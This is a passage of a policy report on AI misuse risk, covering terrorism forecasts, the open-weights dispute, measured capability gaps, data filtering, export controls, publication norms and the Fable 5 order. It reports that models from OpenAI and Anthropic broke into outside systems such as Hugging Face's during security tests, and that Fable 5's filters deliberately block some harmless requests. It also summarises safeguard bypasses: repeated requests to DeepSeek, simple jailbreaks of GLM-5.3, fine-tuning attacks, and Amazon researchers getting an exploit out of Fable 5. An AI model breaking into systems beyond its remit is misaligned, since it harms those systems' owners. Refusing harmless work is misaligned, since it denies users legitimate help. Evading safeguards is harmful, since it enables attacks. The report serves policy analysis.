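Forecasts are another way to deal with missing evidence. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and ask how it happened. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two invented scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The researchers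 worded the predictions so that events could prove them wrong, which makes them more useful than a general warning. But the predictions concern the form of an attack, so they can be tested properly only if one happens, and years without an attack would be little evidence for or against them.

### Do skill, materials and intent still hold people back?

Sceptics argue that getting advice is the smallest obstacle for a would-be terrorist. Making a biological weapon also takes practical skill and the right materials, and very few people want to kill at random on a large scale.

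The laboratory trial supports the view that skill is a barrier. Participants had eight weeks and a stocked laboratory, and 94% did not finish. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that people use "tacit knowledge" to describe very different abilities. Someone can learn to handle liquids in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to a biological weapon needs only the basic skills. The trial is more compatible with this argument than it first appears, because they estimate that a beginner needs weeks or months to run a whole procedure reliably, and the models gave many participants wrong advice. Skill is still a barrier, but probably a lower one than the trial's headline result suggests.

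The sceptics' point about materials has been tested less. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and ingredients, so a novice working alone would probably have done worse than their participants. The weapons developers in Anthropic's cases already had hardware, and the rocket from Yemen seems to have failed anyway. As evidence against the sceptics, AI agents beat the median expert at evading the screening of DNA orders, although this was in a test with no actual purchase. If materials are the main limit, AI may add more to attacks with weapons that are easier to obtain. For that reason, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional terrorism about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction.

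Intent is the hardest to study. Broekaert and Clarke examined how the Islamic State had adopted earlier technologies, to keep expectations about its use of AI realistic, though they also warn about rare surprises and open-source models. CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to agree that other obstacles matter. They predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, which would still be a very serious increase in risk.

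Skill is the only one of these limits that applies to computer crime. Many people already want to steal money or data, they need little more than a computer, and AI can now supply much of the expertise. The sceptics' reasoning therefore implies that AI would do harm there first, as it did. In biology, their case is strong for a lone beginner using the models of 2025, but weaker for trained scientists in a state laboratory, who already have the skill and materials and whose intentions outsiders can only guess. None of the four trials measured how much AI helps such scientists.

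## Should the weights of powerful models be public?

Extortionists, spies and weapons developers who used Anthropic's models had to go through its service, so the company could study them and close their accounts. It could not have shut them out if they had downloaded the models. Even so, most large American technology companies and many academics want powerful models to remain free to download. Some of them expect people to misuse open models, but think it would be worse to leave AI to a few companies.

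### How open weights became the main dispute

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. OpenAI had worried that sharing GPT-2 with more partners would make a leak more likely, and the LLaMA leak showed that one leaked copy was enough to make a model's weights widely available. Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

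In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, sent the department a *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that called the line between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary and predicted that open models would increase competition. In July 2024 the department concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the most capable models and be ready to act if the risks grew. That was sensible for the models of 2024, but monitoring can only inform decisions about later models, because weights can't be recalled once they are public.

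In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a free model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model in mathematics and programming. OpenAI followed in August with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell below the company's threshold for high risk. This was a better test than trying the model with its refusals intact, but it covered only the methods the staff tried.

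By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese. On July 16 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes how US officials considered discouraging the use of Chinese models through procurement restrictions, security warnings and other regulatory pressure. In 2025 the commerce department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to a blacklist that would prevent Americans from accessing the laboratories' technology without a licence. American companies began to fear that Chinese models would be banned.

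### The case for openness

The industry responded with a letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 organisations that had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Meta, Google, Hugging Face and EleutherAI also signed, and OpenAI signed later.

The signatories argue first that attackers already use advanced AI, so people who protect computer systems need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Second, they argue that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many people can examine an open one and develop safeguards for it. Third, they argue that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology to a few providers. Startups, universities and public bodies can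 adapt an open model without training one themselves, and keep their data on their own machines.

The argument about scrutiny is well supported. Researchers complained for years that they could not inspect GPT-3's weights or training data, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses open weights for some of its work. The comparison with open-source software, which the signatories rely on heavily, is weaker. When a programmer fixes a bug in open code, others can read the fix and install it. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a criminal who has downloaded a model with poor safeguards has no reason to replace it with a better-protected one.

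The case for independence became much stronger after the June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. A hospital running an open model on its own computers would have kept its access. Willison thought the episode gave the signatories good reason to worry about a similar order against open models.

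Yoav Artzi, a professor at Cornell University, adds some arguments that are less common in industry statements. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) suggests that having many different models may keep people's thinking from converging and encourage developers to rethink how the technology works. Open models are also easier to run on a person's own device, which protects privacy. But Artzi thinks supporters of openness avoid the question of who will pay. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, whereas training a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware and electricity.

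### The case against

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, block users or withdraw it. People can often remove the model's refusals, but they may not need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by repeating the request a few times.

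Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves some suspicion. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found much the same with another open model, Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks or break into a simulated network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

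Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. In Anthropic's statement, he calls open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agrees that they help competition. He rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that attackers will have a large advantage.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the defence argument even for computer security. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. The results of Project Glasswing fit this argument. However, defenders left out of such a programme would still be better off with an open model than with nothing.

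Supporters of openness have two good replies. The first is that closed models are dangerous too. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's, during security tests. As Artzi points out, though, Hugging Face at least knew whom to hold responsible. The victim of an attack by a downloaded model may never find out who ran it.

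The other reply is that the predicted disaster has not happened. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6, more than a month after the model's weights came out, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is short, and attacks with open models are unusually hard to trace because no company has records of how people use them.

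### Who gains from each position?

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial or professional interest in the outcome. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) explains that Nvidia sells the chips needed to run open models, and that its biggest customers are trying to build their own chips. Replit, which sells software built on other companies' models, expects open ones to lower prices. OpenAI sells closed models, but it had to work closely with the government before a recent release and may fear further interference. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Artzi says that he and other academics depend on open models for their research, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

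Anthropic, by contrast, has a commercial reason to oppose open weights, since free models compete with the ones it sells. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied he was protecting his business. But a commercial motive cannot fully explain who signed. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, yet Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

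Concessions that people make against their own interest are more informative. The letter's signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on August 17 he warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He could consistently believe both, but the warning is significant because OpenAI had signed the letter.

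### How far behind are open models?

Keeping the best weights private gives society time to prepare, and how much time depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. In the second, they had to work through simulated company networks. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows which closed model each open model most resembled.

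| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The estimated gap of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. AISI trusts the network results less than the task results because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no security staff or defensive software. AISI also did not try to get the most out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

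The open models were much cheaper. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help when success is only a matter of luck, but they don't make up for a skill the model lacks.

The results for Kimi K3 show why an average can be misleading. AISI and CAISI found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also never took full control of a target in 41 tests of exploiting browser flaws, whereas the best models did so about 20 times. Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs. If its true success rate is one in ten, someone who used it to attack twenty equally weak networks could expect to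 break into two.

The testers had also turned off the American models' safeguards. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but criminals who use the public versions have to get past the safeguards first. For them, an open model that is six months behind may already be more useful than the best closed one.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it in Anthropic's tests after only about four months. The gap looks larger on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score, but Claude Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, scored 78%.

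A few months helps software makers more than it helps customers who are slow to install fixes, and it does little for anyone preparing for a pandemic. One company also can't lengthen this period on its own. Amodei argues that Chinese companies stay close behind partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and Artzi notes that some people doubt the recent accusations. If Amodei is right, keeping the weights secret matters less than it seems, because competitors can learn a lot from a model's outputs.

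### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some researchers are trying to make open models less dangerous even when someone is determined to misuse them. The simplest method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who wants to misuse the model then has to teach it that material first, whereas a model that was only trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it back.

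In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if the user supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a beginner more than an expert who already has the right papers. The largest open models of 2026 are about 400 times bigger than the ones tested, and may be able to work out more of the missing information.

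Another method makes safeguards harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards made this way survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues then defeated the method with modest changes to the attack. This is a serious problem for a model that nobody can update, because its safeguards have to withstand every attack invented after its release, and researchers can test them only against the attacks they know. In his statement, Amodei mentions a newer approach, modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio.

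The best measurement from a leading model comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3 released on October 23, 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise during development. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

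The company then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. Each version had three attempts to turn a flaw into full control of the program. The version trained on all the data succeeded in 90.5% of tasks, and the filtered version in 81%. The older K3 succeeded in 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

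Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so the published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. The result suggests that filtering works less well for hacking than for biology. A model can write good code without knowing how to handle biological viruses, but much of what a hacker needs is an understanding of how programs work. Moonshot also started from K3, which already had some hacking ability, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning.

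Moonshot argues that open access helps people who check old software for flaws, and that such abilities should spread gradually. It does not want an open model to advance what AI can do in hacking, and says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule has the usual weakness of comparisons with competitors' models, and it equates a closed model that refuses most attackers with an open one that cannot reliably refuse. Moonshot also reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that model instead.

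### Tiered release, export controls and licences

Governments and companies have tried or proposed several ways to control who gets powerful models.

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Vetted users get the strongest model first | The advantage ends when someone publishes a similar model |
| Export controls on models | A company needs a licence before foreigners can use its model | They do not reach copies already published, or models made abroad |
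| Export controls on chips | Rival countries get less hardware for training | They do nothing about models that already exist |
| Tests or licences before release | Someone checks each powerful model before the public gets it | Other countries would have to do the same |

Tiered release has the best record so far, mainly because of Glasswing. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. But whoever chooses the first users has considerable power. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the government had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

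A developer can also combine tiered access with open weights. Z.ai planned to let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before publishing its weights. Such testing is worthwhile because it could reveal an unexpected danger while the company can still withhold the weights. But two weeks is far too short a head start for defenders.

Export controls have mostly applied to closed models, although open ones are easier for a foreign government to obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the largest closed models. The rule excluded open weights and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy website, attributes the exemption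 for open weights partly to the backlash against a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of very large models responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse. The contributor expects people to get around controls on open models, because such controls are meant to keep particular people from seeing public information, and would prefer that developers decide how to release each model based on its risk.

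The day after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could use across borders, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Z.ai must have prepared the release earlier, so the order did not cause it. But a government that makes closed models unreliable gives foreign customers a good reason to switch to open ones, which it cannot control. The order's legal basis is also uncertain. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and a model in an American data centre answers it.

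Controls on chips are more practical, because officials can inspect and seize physical goods. Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he says cannot build models more powerful than America's without them. He admits that smuggling is rampant. The policy could delay the next dangerous open model from China, but not one from an American or European company, and it would hold back Chinese researchers with no harmful purpose. Another Just Security article argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

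Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain points, even though a developer loses control of weights once they are public. Hardware may be one such point, both before and after a release. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each, far more memory than a home computer has. Many people who want to run a model this large will have to rent machines, and the rental companies could check their customers. These checks would not stop a government or anyone content with a smaller model.

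The United States has chosen milder measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule to make companies disclose which Chinese models they use (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The article gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service software runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese technology, but criminals would be unlikely to comply with it.

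Testing before release is the most widely supported proposal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, whose voluntary reviews could later become compulsory. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with weaker ones exempt. The letter's signatories also ask for rigorous evaluation, but they want restrictions to follow "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a service, which its owner can correct after something goes wrong, but it would take effect too late for open weights unless a convincing test counts as demonstrating harm.

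The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 takes the opposite approach. People familiar with it told reporters that it covers the most advanced closed American models but not American open-weight ones, at least until those become more capable. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, summarises their account. The case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for closed ones, though the exemption makes some sense while American open models are weaker. American tests also do nothing about weights published in China unless China takes part. Amodei thinks China might, at least to prevent biological attacks, which threaten it too.

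### Are model weights speech?

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards.

The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission under export rules, so he sued. A federal district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An article in Lawfare uses this history to argue against a general right to distribute weights. The court relied partly on the fact that people can read source code and express ideas to each other in it, but people don't read a model's weights to learn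 what its developer thinks. An appeals court agreed with Bernstein in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the court could decide, so the case left no binding answer even for source code.

Another contributor to Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to count as speech themselves because they are made from human expression and exist to produce more of it. If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test, which requires the government to show that its rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Preventing a pandemic would surely be compelling, but the government would still need good evidence that the particular model was dangerous and that a milder rule would not work. The argument is harder to apply to a model that designs proteins or controls a robot.

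In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. These might be based on an older line of court cases. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because the censor could delay a film for too long without a judge's involvement. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a ban, and carry the burden of proof. Licensing for weights could follow the same rules, with a published threshold, a short deadline and a quick appeal. This would also make it harder for officials to favour particular companies or punish developers for their models' political opinions.

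Such a system would be easier to defend if it covered only weights. Bernstein's paper was plainly speech, and so is an article that explains how to train a dangerous model, even if a skilled reader could use it to build one.

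## Who now decides what AI research is published, and on what grounds?

Nobody needs a licence to publish an AI paper. For most of the field's history, authors and the conferences that reviewed their work decided what was published. Companies now employ many of the leading researchers and control what they may publish, and in 2026 the US government also began to take part in these decisions.

### Ethics review at conferences

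After the 2019 NeurIPS conference, people on Twitter attacked some of the papers it had accepted. One described a program that drew a person's face from a recording of their voice, and a well-known AI ethics researcher called it transphobic. Another tried to predict whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or a right-leaning publication, and included a way to alter politicians' faces to match either leaning. "Taylor", who helped organise the 2020 conference, told Shevlane that the previous committee had left the problem for the 2020 committee to solve.

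In 2020 the organisers began requiring authors to add a "broader impact statement" about how their work might affect society. Authors got extra space for the statement and could write that the question did not apply. The idea came from Brent Hecht and colleagues, who had argued in 2018 that it was irresponsible for papers to mention only the benefits of AI. That year the organisers also let reviewers flag papers for ethics review, and recruited ethics reviewers from company ethics teams and from researchers who study fairness and accountability in computing.

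The conference rejected four of its more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds that year. The number is low partly because the ethics reviewers saw only papers with a good chance of acceptance on their scientific merits. A paper could not be rejected for a poor impact statement, although a thoughtful one could improve its chances.

Many researchers disliked the broader impact statements, and a survey that Shevlane quotes found that some were nonchalant about them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that the statements covered topics such as privacy and the environment, and varied in how specific and certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that a requirement to write them needs better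 incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion.

By then NeurIPS had replaced the statement with a checklist. Authors use it to report whether they have discussed possible harms and, in later versions, whether they have described safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but offers a stock sentence for authors who see nothing in particular to discuss. ICLR has a code of ethics and lets authors add an ethics statement. These rules make researchers consider harm, or at least say they have, but give little guidance on what to withhold.

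### Why peer review is a weak check

Shevlane argues that the conference system is poorly suited to controlling dangerous technology. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, while harm often comes from a long series of papers, none of them alarming by itself. Researchers are also somewhat removed from the people who apply their methods, so neither authors nor reviewers can easily predict a general technique's effects. Authors also have an incentive to stick to uncontroversial topics in their statements, since discussing surveillance or weapons frankly may only attract objections.

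Conference organisers' main power is to accept or reject a paper, which can greatly affect its authors' careers but does little to deter a criminal from using it. Authors often post a paper online when they submit it, and the conferences generally tolerate this. By the time an ethics reviewer reads a paper describing a dangerous method, anyone may already have downloaded it.

Shevlane took notes on 14 papers from the 2021 conference and their reviews. Much of the discussion was about how researchers had treated the people they studied or how they wrote about ethics, and the usual remedy was to change the wording. He concludes that the system mainly educates researchers. That is modest but useful in a field whose most influential papers had almost never mentioned harm.

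In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a Nazi atomic bomb, persuaded colleagues to delay publishing their papers on nuclear fission. They would send each paper to *Physical Review*, which would record when it arrived but publish it later. If two teams made the same discovery, the record could settle who deserved the credit. The scheme failed when French physicists published the key result in *Nature*. AI conferences could keep similar records, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to publish quickly, but researchers who did not join could still publish the same findings.

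### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In March 2019, soon after OpenAI held back most of GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner and asked them to act as the review panel of an imaginary company. The panel had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough with malicious uses, such as software that finds security flaws or generates realistic video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report that the 20 people surveyed afterwards split into three camps. Some thought openness was nearly always best, others favoured review before publication, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that any restrictions should follow common standards across laboratories.

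Many participants also thought it was easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it. Once the project is finished, the team has spent the money and wants the credit, and news of the result may leak. Conference review comes at the end, when these pressures are strongest.

The Partnership on AI addressed this in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a 2021 white paper with six recommendations for three groups:

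- Individual researchers should disclose more about their work, and should make a habit of discussing its possible consequences.
- Heads of laboratories should review those consequences earlier in a project, and should commend researchers who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider such consequences in peer review, and should set up a separate process for papers that raise serious risks.

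Conferences came closest to adopting the white paper's recommendations for them, though NeurIPS had introduced its ethics review a year before the paper. It is harder to check whether laboratories followed the advice, because companies seldom announce that they have abandoned a dangerous project. A commendation is also a small reward compared with a published paper.

The Partnership describes several obstacles that researchers could face in following the advice. A conference that requires public data may reject a team for withholding it, and a funder may have made full publication a condition of its grant. If a laboratory delays a release to work on safeguards, a competitor may launch a similar system without any. The Partnership also recognises the danger that a company might describe protecting its trade secrets as responsible publication.

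It is also often unclear whom an AI researcher should warn. For example, no company can fix people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but would then have to check who they were and might be accused of gatekeeping.

### Managed access in biology

In biology there is sometimes an obvious group to warn, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. These companies use software to check whether customers are ordering genes from dangerous organisms or genes for toxins. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 toxins and other hazardous proteins. The new versions had different sequences but similar predicted structures, so some might still have worked. The screening programs missed many of the redesigned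 proteins.

The team, led by researchers at Microsoft, first alerted the makers of the screening software and helped them improve it. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. *Science* published the paper only after this, without the sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, keeps this material and sorts it by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want it must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and experts review each request.

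This arrangement is called managed access. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 wanted something similar, so that people with a legitimate need could still get the details. Managed access keeps some of the benefit of publication, because other scientists can repeat the work. But a small committee can turn down a good scientist it has never heard of, and it can check an applicant's employer more easily than their intentions.

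Managed access suited this study unusually well. Only a few firms make screening software, and they could fix it before publication. The paper could also report its main result without the dangerous sequences. A computer scientist who finds a better way to train models has no comparable group of defenders to warn, and often cannot explain the discovery without revealing the method.

### When companies decide

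A company can stop its employees from publishing, which a conference cannot do. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers about generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince more colleagues before submitting their work. One person interviewed could not imagine the company now publishing anything like the 2017 Google paper on the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models.

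Most of the examples Google staff gave were commercial. Some said the company had held back a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and another about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Neither paper would have helped terrorists much. A six-month wait before publication may also slow careless competitors, but the reported aim was to keep Google ahead. OpenAI had given much the same reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

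Anthropic had a stronger safety argument a year later, when it announced on April 7, 2026 that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

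The company did publish some of what it had learned, describing some flaws that programmers had already fixed. For many others it posted a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal what the document says, but the company can later use it to prove that the document existed when the hash was posted. This provides a record of who found something first, which is what Szilard wanted from *Physical Review*, without a journal.

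The developer Simon Willison thought the decision was justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026). Anthropic gave up sales to many customers who would have paid for the model. It also promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

But the restriction had commercial advantages too. Once their free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity for a company about to sell shares. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that business was growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model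 had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first.

What a company withholds is better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. Anthropic published flaws after they were fixed and kept unfixed ones secret, which is what a company worried about attackers would do. DeepMind reportedly withheld an unflattering comparison with a rival, which would mainly protect DeepMind itself.

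Soon afterwards, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered these safeguards good enough for a public release. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

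### What outside science loses

More is lost when a company hides a method than when it restricts a model. Google's transformer paper let other researchers build on the idea, including many who later competed with Google. If Google had kept it secret, progress would probably have been slower, and fewer people would have understood the resulting systems. Some people who worry about AI would welcome slower progress, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, and a company that publishes only flattering comparisons gives others a false picture of how safe its models are.

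Restricting a model mostly affects who can test it. Outside scientists could read Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview but could not check it unless they worked for a partner. The safeguards on public models cause smaller, everyday problems. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some probably harmless requests, because this made it harder for harmful ones to get through. The company also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the filters. A researcher with confidential data might reasonably object to that.

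Companies can reduce these losses by letting outsiders apply for access, as Anthropic now does for security work. But the companies still choose the criteria, and a scientist who wants to show that a model is unsafe has to ask permission from the firm that sells it. The Partnership on AI suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, to advise laboratories and reviewers on difficult publication decisions. Anthropic wrote that an independent body, bringing together companies and government, might be ideal for running projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

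### The order against Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered a stop to its use, and that of Mythos 5, by foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without a detailed explanation of the security concern.

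The reason turned out to be a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The law firm Steptoe, citing Axios, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials.

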